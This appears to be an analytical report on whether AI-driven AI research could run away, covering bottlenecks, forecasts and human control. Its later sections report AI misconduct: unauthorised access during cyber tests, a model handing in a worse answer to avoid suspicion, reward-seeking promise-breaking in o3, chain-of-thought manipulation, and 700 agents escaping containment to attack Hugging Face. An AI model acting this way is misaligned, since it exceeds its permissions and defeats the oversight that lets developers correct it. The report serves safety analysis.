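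Returns may also differ between parts of model development. AI helps most with work that software can check, so it may speed up one part and leave another almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI keeps reducing the compute needed for only one of them. Overall efficiency improves rapidly at first, but it can never more than double, because the other process still needs as much compute as before. Returns measured during such a spurt would be well above 1, shortly before progress slowed. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

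For this reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Such measurements are still evidence, but it helps to know whether returns are rising or falling, and how much shorter the rounds of the loop could get.

### How strong the loop is now

The ratio r describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the feedback is today, while people do much of it. They multiply three quantities:

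strength of the loop = (returns to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better software)

If the product is above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. They set the returns to research at 1. From data on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires about 15% more research productivity per point. Based on the uplift that AI engineers report, the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only half, and the strength of the loop is about 0.6.

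This calculation, which its authors call rough, could be wrong in either direction. The 9% depends on reported uplift, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If a reported uplift of 4× were really 2×, the figure would fall by half. But the threshold may also be too high, because it assumes returns to research of 1, based on efficiency growing threefold a year. With the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues found, and everything else unchanged, the loop would need only about 9.4% per point to keep accelerating, which is very close to the estimated 9%. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

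A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. In the growth model, a loop with constant strength s eventually makes software efficiency grow 1 / (1 − s) times as fast as growth in staff and compute alone would sustain. With s = 0.6, software would end up improving 2.5 times as fast and then hold that pace. An acceleration as large as the one METR measured is therefore possible without a runaway.

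### Naam's case against an explosion, and the replies

The best-known sceptical argument of 2026 uses the same framework and reaches a more negative result. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on 27 September, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is just to sustain itself. He argues that impressive figures for AI activity translate into much smaller gains in research, that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed merely to stop progress from slowing. He saw no sign of a runaway acceleration. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

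Naam's argument about diminishing returns is sound within its limits, and OpenAI's rapidly rising spending on agents supports it. His estimate of the loop's strength is harder to defend. It amounts to 0.1–0.2, whereas Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he cites, get about 0.6. If their other assumptions hold, Naam's estimate would require each index point to add only 1.5–3% to research productivity.

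METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five weeks after Naam's essay, is also evidence against his estimate. A loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would in the long run make software improve only 11–25% faster, far less than the doubling that METR tentatively attributed mostly to AI. Naam and METR could both be right if the doubling is a temporary jump caused by staff adopting agents within a single year, or if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. Otherwise, the loop is probably stronger than Naam thought, though it could still be too weak to sustain itself.

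Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, draws a much stronger conclusion from METR's result. Linch argues that a twofold speed-up in progress this year means companies may soon see a fourfold one, then an eightfold one. But Linch also accepts Cotra's estimate that doubling the pace of progress took roughly a tenfold speed-up in research work. If that relationship held, a fourfold pace would take a hundredfold speed-up in research work, and an eightfold pace would take a thousandfold one. AI might provide this, but the first doubling is no evidence that it will. It is easier to accept Linch's more cautious claim that even if the doubling never repeats, extrapolating from it could put AI that surpasses people in every cognitive domain as early as 2028 or 2029.

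Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their productivity. In the growth model, this weakness would keep people in the loop and prevent research effort from rising in proportion to A, whatever the value of r.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the debate is about the right thing. Introducing Naam's essay on his blog, he wrote that AI was improving so quickly that it would soon be strongly superhuman in most respects with or without an explosion. The mathematics partly supports him. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, every year would still bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate, whatever the value of r. But r matters more for how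 much warning people would get. If r were well below 1, a company that had just doubled its pace could expect to need more staff, more compute or a new advance in automation to double it again, and people can see all of these coming. Software alone could produce the next doubling if r were well above 1.

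## Finding what could hold the loop back

Even if returns to research are high enough for software progress to feed itself, the loop could stall for lack of something AI doesn't supply. People may have to do one of the steps. Experiments need chips, and a large training run takes weeks however quickly its designers think. Someone also has to choose well among the thousands of things agents could try. These limits leave different traces in a company's records, so an evaluator can look for each separately.

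### Steps that people still do

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why speeding up one part of a computation often does so little for the whole. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time and that AI does a share p of the work k times as fast. That share now takes p/k, the rest still takes 1 − p, and the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its old time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did that 80% instantly, the other 20% would still take as long as before, and the project would be 5 times as fast. If AI instead did 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project would be about 5.3 times as fast. Extending AI to a few more steps can therefore speed up the project more than making it instant at the steps it already does.

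People inside such a company would notice the remaining steps without doing the calculation. In the first example, work that used to take 20% of a project's time now takes 71%. Anthropic ran into this when Claude began writing most of its code and human review became the new bottleneck. Anthropic also reports that staff who work with Claude now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. The best evidence of this limit would be a log of where projects wait, and for whom. The company would have to keep the log up to date, because removing one bottleneck exposes the next.

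Amdahl's law is also a useful check on claims about uplift. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026. If all tasks had once taken equally long, and Claude had made that 26% instant without helping anywhere else, the work would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come mostly from work that people and Claude do together. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold uplift. Even if AI helps with 95% of what researchers used to do, it must make that 95% about 19 times as fast to reach tenfold overall, so either the estimate is too high or researchers have changed what they do.

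They probably have changed it, at least somewhat. The law assumes that a project contains the same work as before, but a researcher who can have an experiment coded in minutes may run ten rough ones instead of carefully planning one. How much this helps depends on how well the work that has become faster can replace whatever is still scarce, which in AI research is often compute.

### How far labour can replace compute

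More thinking can make up for fewer experiments to some extent. Researchers can design tests more carefully, drop weak ideas before running them, or try them on small models first. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need a test at a scale that takes a great deal of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the disagreement with a standard production function:

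F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. (Kwa's σ measured this for code and other research work.) When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a company short of one can get by with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one helps little without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function.

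To find the ceiling, set K at 1, give labour and compute equal weights, and let labour grow without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks to nothing and leaves

F = (1/2)^(σ/(σ−1)) = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5 this is 2, so unlimited labour only doubles research effort. With σ at 0.8 it is 2⁴, or 16.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10× labour | Effort with 100× labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
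|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no ceiling |

The values of σ are hard to tell apart at first. Across the whole table, a company with ten times the labour gets between 1.8 and 4.3 times the research effort, and other uncertainties could easily hide that difference. At σ = 0.8, research effort could in theory rise sixteenfold, but a company would need about 780 times the labour to get half of that. The table also leaves out the compute that AI agents use. A company that adds AI labour without buying more compute has less left for experiments.

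METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence against the lowest value, σ = 0.5. If AI doubled the pace of capability progress, and software had previously contributed as much as training compute, software must now be improving three times as fast as before. No amount of labour could achieve that at σ = 0.5 with equal weights. But METR also considered a lower figure of 1.3× possible, which would require software to improve only 1.6 times as fast, and σ = 0.5 allows that.

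The elasticity (σ) also affects what runaway progress would require. If σ is above 1, returns to research (r) above 1 are enough, as in the simple growth model. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. None of the central estimates of r that Tadepalli collected reaches 2, though several of the ranges do. Tadepalli's own model deliberately leaves out experiment compute. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort, so progress could run away only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

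A ceiling on research effort would not make the loop harmless. A laboratory that reached even a quarter of the 16× limit would put in four years' worth of research effort each year.

### What laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what laboratories bought as prices changed. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A laboratory that can easily replace labour with compute should then shift heavily towards compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, its compute per researcher should rise by a factor of 2^σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. At that value, compute per researcher rises about sixfold when relative wages double, and compute would be no obstacle to a software intelligence explosion.

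They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the best current models, assuming that this is what researchers need. Such experiments get bigger as the models do, so they became more expensive relative to wages even while each operation got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they have no substitute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

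So the same spending fits either no compute bottleneck or an almost complete one, depending on what counts as a unit of compute. The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem for the second version, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changed. The headcounts also mixed researchers with other staff, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites. The truth is probably somewhere between the two estimates, since small experiments predict a good deal about large models, but not everything.

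Later work has not settled the matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still listed the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and agents as one of the biggest unknowns, and asked companies to publish it. A company could also test the elasticity directly by giving comparable teams different compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Without such a test, a growing queue of experiments that are ready to run, with researchers and agents idle while they wait, would be good evidence that compute had become the limit.

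### Kaplan on algorithms and training runs

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to his statement as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The total covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

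Kaplan's two claims about algorithms and compute are compatible because a company uses compute for much more than the final training run. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Much of that pays for serving customers, but the rest could pay for experiments that together use far more compute than the final run. Finding the algorithms that make a final run cheap may have taken a lot of compute.

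Smaller final runs could still ease the bottleneck. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of near-frontier experiments equals research compute divided by the size of a frontier run. If runs stay below 10²⁶ operations while research compute keeps growing, a laboratory can do more of these experiments every year. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish similarly expects that capabilities may improve faster as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

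Compute is not fixed in practice either. Anthropic's spending on it is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You). But rapid growth was already part of the old trend, and it may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could eventually limit it. Anthropic adds two other possible limits, how fast chips can be made and the bandwidth between them.

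Most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured depended on training at ever larger scale, so compute could also hold back the loop if developers stopped scaling up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. He argues that companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time, so little of the measured gain depends on scale. The objection still applies to outside estimates that compare models many years apart, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

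### Whether agents can choose what to work on

A laboratory can make more progress with the same compute by choosing better experiments. Suppose it has enough compute for 100 experiments, and five of them lead to lasting improvements. If it chose well enough to get ten, it would double its progress. Having agents propose 10,000 candidates would not help unless a person or model could pick out the 100 most worth running.

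Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, doubts that agents will get good enough at this for progress to keep accelerating. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that models are becoming central to how laboratories build models, and in March he expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, a bigger improvement in each round than in the last, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to undermine all three, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute. In hindsight, progress would then look closer to linear than exponential.

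Lambert's first source of friction is that agents can automate only a narrow kind of research. Autoresearch, for example, tries to lower one number, the loss on held-out text. A model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more productive for users, and a model that has improved at some tasks hasn't necessarily improved at designing experiments. He writes that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. The best researchers make many ideas work together. He expects models to level off at research because the range of options and the target are both too wide.

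Anthropic has answered a related objection, that choosing problems matters most and people still do it. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this well. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, people could spend most of their time setting direction, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and steer far more research than before. If that share were 5%, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 20×.

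This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI progress consists of rare flashes of genius, but a weaker one to Lambert, who is mostly talking about incremental work. That work takes judgement at nearly every step, such as deciding whether a small gain in coding is worth a small loss in writing, or whether two improvements will still help when combined. If such decisions arise throughout the process, people can't keep direction-setting as a separate 5% and hand over the rest.

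Anthropic also replies that models may eventually acquire judgement, as they did the ability to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. Their improvement on Anthropic's next-step test gives this some support, but only for small decisions.

So far, the evidence from finished work is mixed. The method that agents found in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study scored extremely well but transferred poorly to production-scale models, which is the kind of loss Lambert describes. The pace of progress also doubled within a year, which is not what he predicted, but METR measured that doubling with a benchmark index, and the narrow improvements he expects agents to be good at raise benchmark scores. A better test would compare how many experiments a company runs with how many of the resulting changes survive into its next production model. If experiments rose tenfold and surviving changes only doubled,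 the loop would be losing most of the extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for a related figure, the share of technical advances that AI produces.

### Training time and feedback from the world

Amdahl's law applies to training runs as well as to people. Suppose a new model takes four months of research and then a two-month training run. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from six months to 2.4, a speedup of 2.5×. Even if the research took no time, the model would still take two months.

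A company can get round this by training a smaller model, spreading the run over more chips, or applying further reinforcement learning to a model it has already pretrained. On the same assumptions about chips as before, 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month if the work divides perfectly. Training time would therefore matter more at several times the present pace than it does now. A sign that it is holding the loop back would be that the time between successive models stops shrinking even though the research behind them keeps getting faster. An evaluator should measure that time between the dates when staff first get each model, because a company can delay a public release for reasons unrelated to research.

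Some feedback takes longer than any training run. Anthropic observes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. But such delays limit what AI does for the world more than they limit the loop, because a laboratory can find out whether a model is good at AI research by giving it to its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI R&D, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. They also report disagreement about whether training data will run short. A shortage of high-quality data could hold models back, but one earlier analysis found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

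### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR had the best view of these limits of any outside group. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

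Outsiders therefore can't tell how METR weighed compute against review, or how much faster it thought progress could get before something ran short. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding is still useful, because a severe shortage that was already slowing the company would have been hard to miss in eleven weeks of interviews and internal data. It is less informative about limits that appear only at higher speed. For example, human code review was not a noticeable bottleneck at Anthropic until Claude could write code faster than people could read it.

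### When forecasters expect the loop to close

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to bring its forecast dates forward sharply. In their 10 November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7× acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November.

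They mainly forecast when what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now think this will likely happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

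| Method used by Lifland and colleagues | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
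| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7× acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

These methods agree more closely than independent ones would because they draw on much the same recent evidence from Anthropic, including METR's estimate and staff's own reports of uplift. The first four also extrapolate an existing trend, so they account for a bottleneck only if it has already slowed that trend. They would miss a shortage of experiment compute that begins in mid-2027. Lifland and colleagues accept that self-reports may be too optimistic, and they reached no firm conclusion about why their model had failed to predict the acceleration. Their model gives a later date than February when they also require it to match an acceleration of only 1.2× in May. Their evidence is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but it doesn't justify much confidence in a particular month.

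OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an "automated AI researcher" but has not given a probability of meeting it, so the date cannot be compared with forecasts. Such a system might set its own research questions while people still decided how much compute it got and whether to deploy what it built.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a prediction closer to full recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He said it is "more likely than not" that by then someone could tell a system to make a better version of itself and it would do so "completely autonomously". This would require more autonomy than OpenAI's goal, but perhaps less research skill than a Superhuman AI Researcher has. A model might build a slightly better successor by repeating a known training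 recipe with a few modest improvements, while remaining a worse researcher than the best people. Clark's prediction could therefore come true while research judgement still limits the pace.

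## Judging whether people would keep control

People could keep control of a loop in which AI does nearly all the work, as long as they can find out what the models are doing and correct or stop them in time. They could also lose control while the loop is still partly open, if they keep approving work they no longer understand. People could lose control of a faster loop in four ways. Agents may produce work faster than people can review it. A flaw in one model may pass to the models it helps to build. Dangerous abilities may arrive before the tests and safeguards for them are ready. A few people inside one company may hold models that nobody outside has seen. A company can be well protected against one of these and badly exposed to another, so an evaluator has to examine each separately.

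### When work outruns review

Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can make its agents wait for the reviewers, or it can let people read a smaller share of the work. If people read less, they can gradually lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

How much this matters depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose people read a random 5% of the changes that agents make to the code, and recognise every flaw they see. A flaw repeated in 50 changes then has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of appearing in at least one change they read, while a flaw in a single change has a 5% chance. Sampling is therefore likely to catch repeated flaws but miss rare ones, including any that a model introduces only when it detects little chance of review.

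Anthropic's search for misconduct by its own models shows how many transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) such a search can involve. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts, and that a fourth incident came to light only in August, while staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

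At five minutes each, a person would need about 380 years of full-time work to read 9.2 million transcripts. AI review made possible a check that people could never have done by hand. But Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude, and nobody looked closely at the 98% that the initial scan passed over. The review also found problems worryingly late. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic found it, the company had built Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. If a successor takes two months to build, a check that takes seven months comes too late to protect it.

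Reviewers can also read a model's chain of thought, but this is becoming less reliable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's Pachocki warned that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their own chain of thought and can sometimes finish complex tasks without writing one. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasingly important limit on AI progress, but it will limit progress only if companies slow down when their confidence is low.

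One reply is to build better reviewers. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to build an AI system that answers questions about another model, such as whether it has an objective it wouldn't admit to. The system would learn first from a large collection of experiments on that model, then from reinforcement learning on oversight tasks with verified answers. Models became good at coding through plentiful practice, and the plan would give them similar practice at oversight. Its weak point is the verified answers. Researchers can be sure of the right answer when they planted the flaw themselves, but the system's skill would have to carry over to flaws nobody knows about.

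A company can test any reviewer, human or AI, by planting flaws in real work and measuring what share the reviewer misses. This miss rate is much more informative than the share of changes that someone has approved.

### How a flaw could pass to a successor

A model can affect its successor by writing the training code, producing training examples, scoring the successor's answers or helping to design its tests. A flaw can pass to the successor through any of these without the model intending it. For example, a model that overrates confident answers will reward its successor for giving them. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data written by an AI can pass safety screening and still make the model trained on it misaligned.

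Reinforcement learning may create a flaw of this kind. A model may learn to do whatever it thinks its grader (often another model) rewards, instead of what its developers want. Both motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two motives by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

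Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly kept or broke its word depending on what it thought would score well. It also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. The model's behaviour changed less between the stages when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other. This control suggests that training had made the model more attentive to graders in particular, and not just more easily swayed by documents.

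These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a model available to the public. But safety training may not solve the problem. A model that acts to please graders will do the same when they test its alignment, and training against its bad behaviour may teach it only what those graders dislike. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If a model like that were asked to help build its successor, it would probably aim for one that does well on the company's tests, whether or not it was what the company wanted.

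Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal account of the training pressures that make such traits more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. A model gets little practice at a trick that works on only one kind of task when there are hundreds of kinds, but working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. If the prediction holds at full scale, it is awkward for developers, who vary the training partly to make models more generally capable.

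Similar mathematics gives a more hopeful result in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It borrows from population genetics, treating a behaviour as something that becomes more or less common according to the advantage it confers. In simple form,

dL/dt = κη × g

L is the log-odds of the behaviour (the logarithm of how often it appears divided by how often it doesn't), and t counts batches of training. The selective advantage, g, is how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If κη × g is 0.05, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts appears in half of them after about 92 batches. If developers change the reward so that g is the same size but negative, the behaviour declines at the same rate. Across 318 training runs, the equation predicted well how far a changed reward would suppress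 misbehaviour. Developers could therefore forecast some bad traits before reinforcement learning starts, and prevent them. They could not do this for a trait that stays hidden from the grader, because the reward can act only on behaviour that the grader detects.

### A worked example of inherited flaws

Suppose that each new generation has a 2% chance of a serious flaw getting past all the checks. Nobody has measured the real figure. If the generations are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Faster development raises the yearly risk even if the checks are just as good. The risk is 2% a year with one new generation a year, and about 11% with one every two months.

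The 2% may depend on the doubtful assumption that reviewers' errors are unrelated. Suppose a company uses two reviewers, each of which misses 14% of serious flaws, and every generation has such a flaw. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the flaw 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14). But if both reviewers are copies of the same model, they may miss exactly the same flaws. The second reviewer then adds nothing, the miss rate is 14%, and the chance of at least one miss in ten generations rises to 78%.

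Errors can also be correlated from one generation to the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's methods have a lasting blind spot, which lets a flaw through in 20% of generations, and a 90% chance that they let no flaws through. The average miss rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one miss in ten generations falls to 9%, because the misses are concentrated in the cases with a blind spot. A company with the blind spot would miss two flaws in ten generations on average, and a good record in the early generations would be poor evidence that it was safe.

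Later correction helps a great deal. If the checks on each new generation remove an inherited flaw with probability c, the chance f that the current model is flawed changes as follows:

fₙ₊₁ = 0.02 × (1 − fₙ) + (1 − c) × fₙ

| Assumption | At least one miss in ten generations | Tenth model is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no later correction | 18% | 18% |
| Independent errors, c = 0.1 | 18% | 12% |
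| Independent errors, c = 0.5 | 18% | 4% |
| Lasting blind spot possible, no later correction | 9% | 9% |
| Two reviewers with identical errors, no later correction | 78% | 78% |

A company that fixes half of its inherited flaws in each generation is in a fairly good position, as long as a flawed model does nothing irreversible in the meantime. But c is probably lowest for the flaws that matter most. They got through once, so the same kind of check is likely to miss them again, and a flawed model may by then be helping to run the checks. New methods and outside evaluators can raise c because they are likely to make different mistakes.

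Finding a flaw in one model is not enough to remove it from later ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents in its cybersecurity tests to poor operational security and to two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both flaws in the documentation of earlier models. Their recurrence doesn't show that one model passed them to the next, since similar training could produce the same flaws each time.

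Misalignment can spread between running copies of a model without any training, for instance through messages or shared files. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds no discussion of this in the risk assessments for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 or Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic's report on Mythos does discuss it, but the report's overall risk assessment doesn't refer to that discussion.

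### When abilities arrive before tests and safeguards

Evaluators need time to write hard tasks and find out how people do on them, and a faster loop gives them less time. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't set a limit without developing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about which measures of success and information to focus on in an open-ended research task.

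Judgements of that kind now support much of the case that current models are safe. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR gave its verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

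METR had reached a similar position in May about a different danger, that a model might automate research and development. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report. It agreed because later evidence indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to do that. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which is roughly what METR measured in October.

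A safety argument that relies on what models can't do gets weaker with each more capable model. If a company expects its models to stay safely limited for another year at the old pace of progress, doubling the pace leaves it six months to find a better argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges several ways its argument could fail. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. All three would probably be more likely with more capable models.

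Safeguards, like tests, can fall behind. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that AI researchers share. A small team from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 700 agents isolated from one another, but the agents found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none of them could have achieved alone.

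The incident was a failure of containment, not a case of AI building its successor. It is relevant to closed-loop development because companies also want large groups of agents to do research, and testing one agent at a time would not have revealed what 700 could do together. The incident is evidence that safeguards can fail at a leading company, but also that people there could still intervene afterwards, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training.

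An optimist could reply that progress has been rapid but not wildly surprising. METR thought Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, and failures so far have given companies warnings they could act on. This is a fair point about 2026, but it is less reassuring about a period when several generations of models arrive in the time an investigation takes.

### When only insiders can see the models

Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Anthropic's August risk report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The public learned of Model 2 only when Anthropic published the report (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). A faster loop makes such delays matter more, even if they don't get longer. If staff have a model three months before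 anyone else and progress has doubled in speed, outsiders are behind by what used to be six months of progress.

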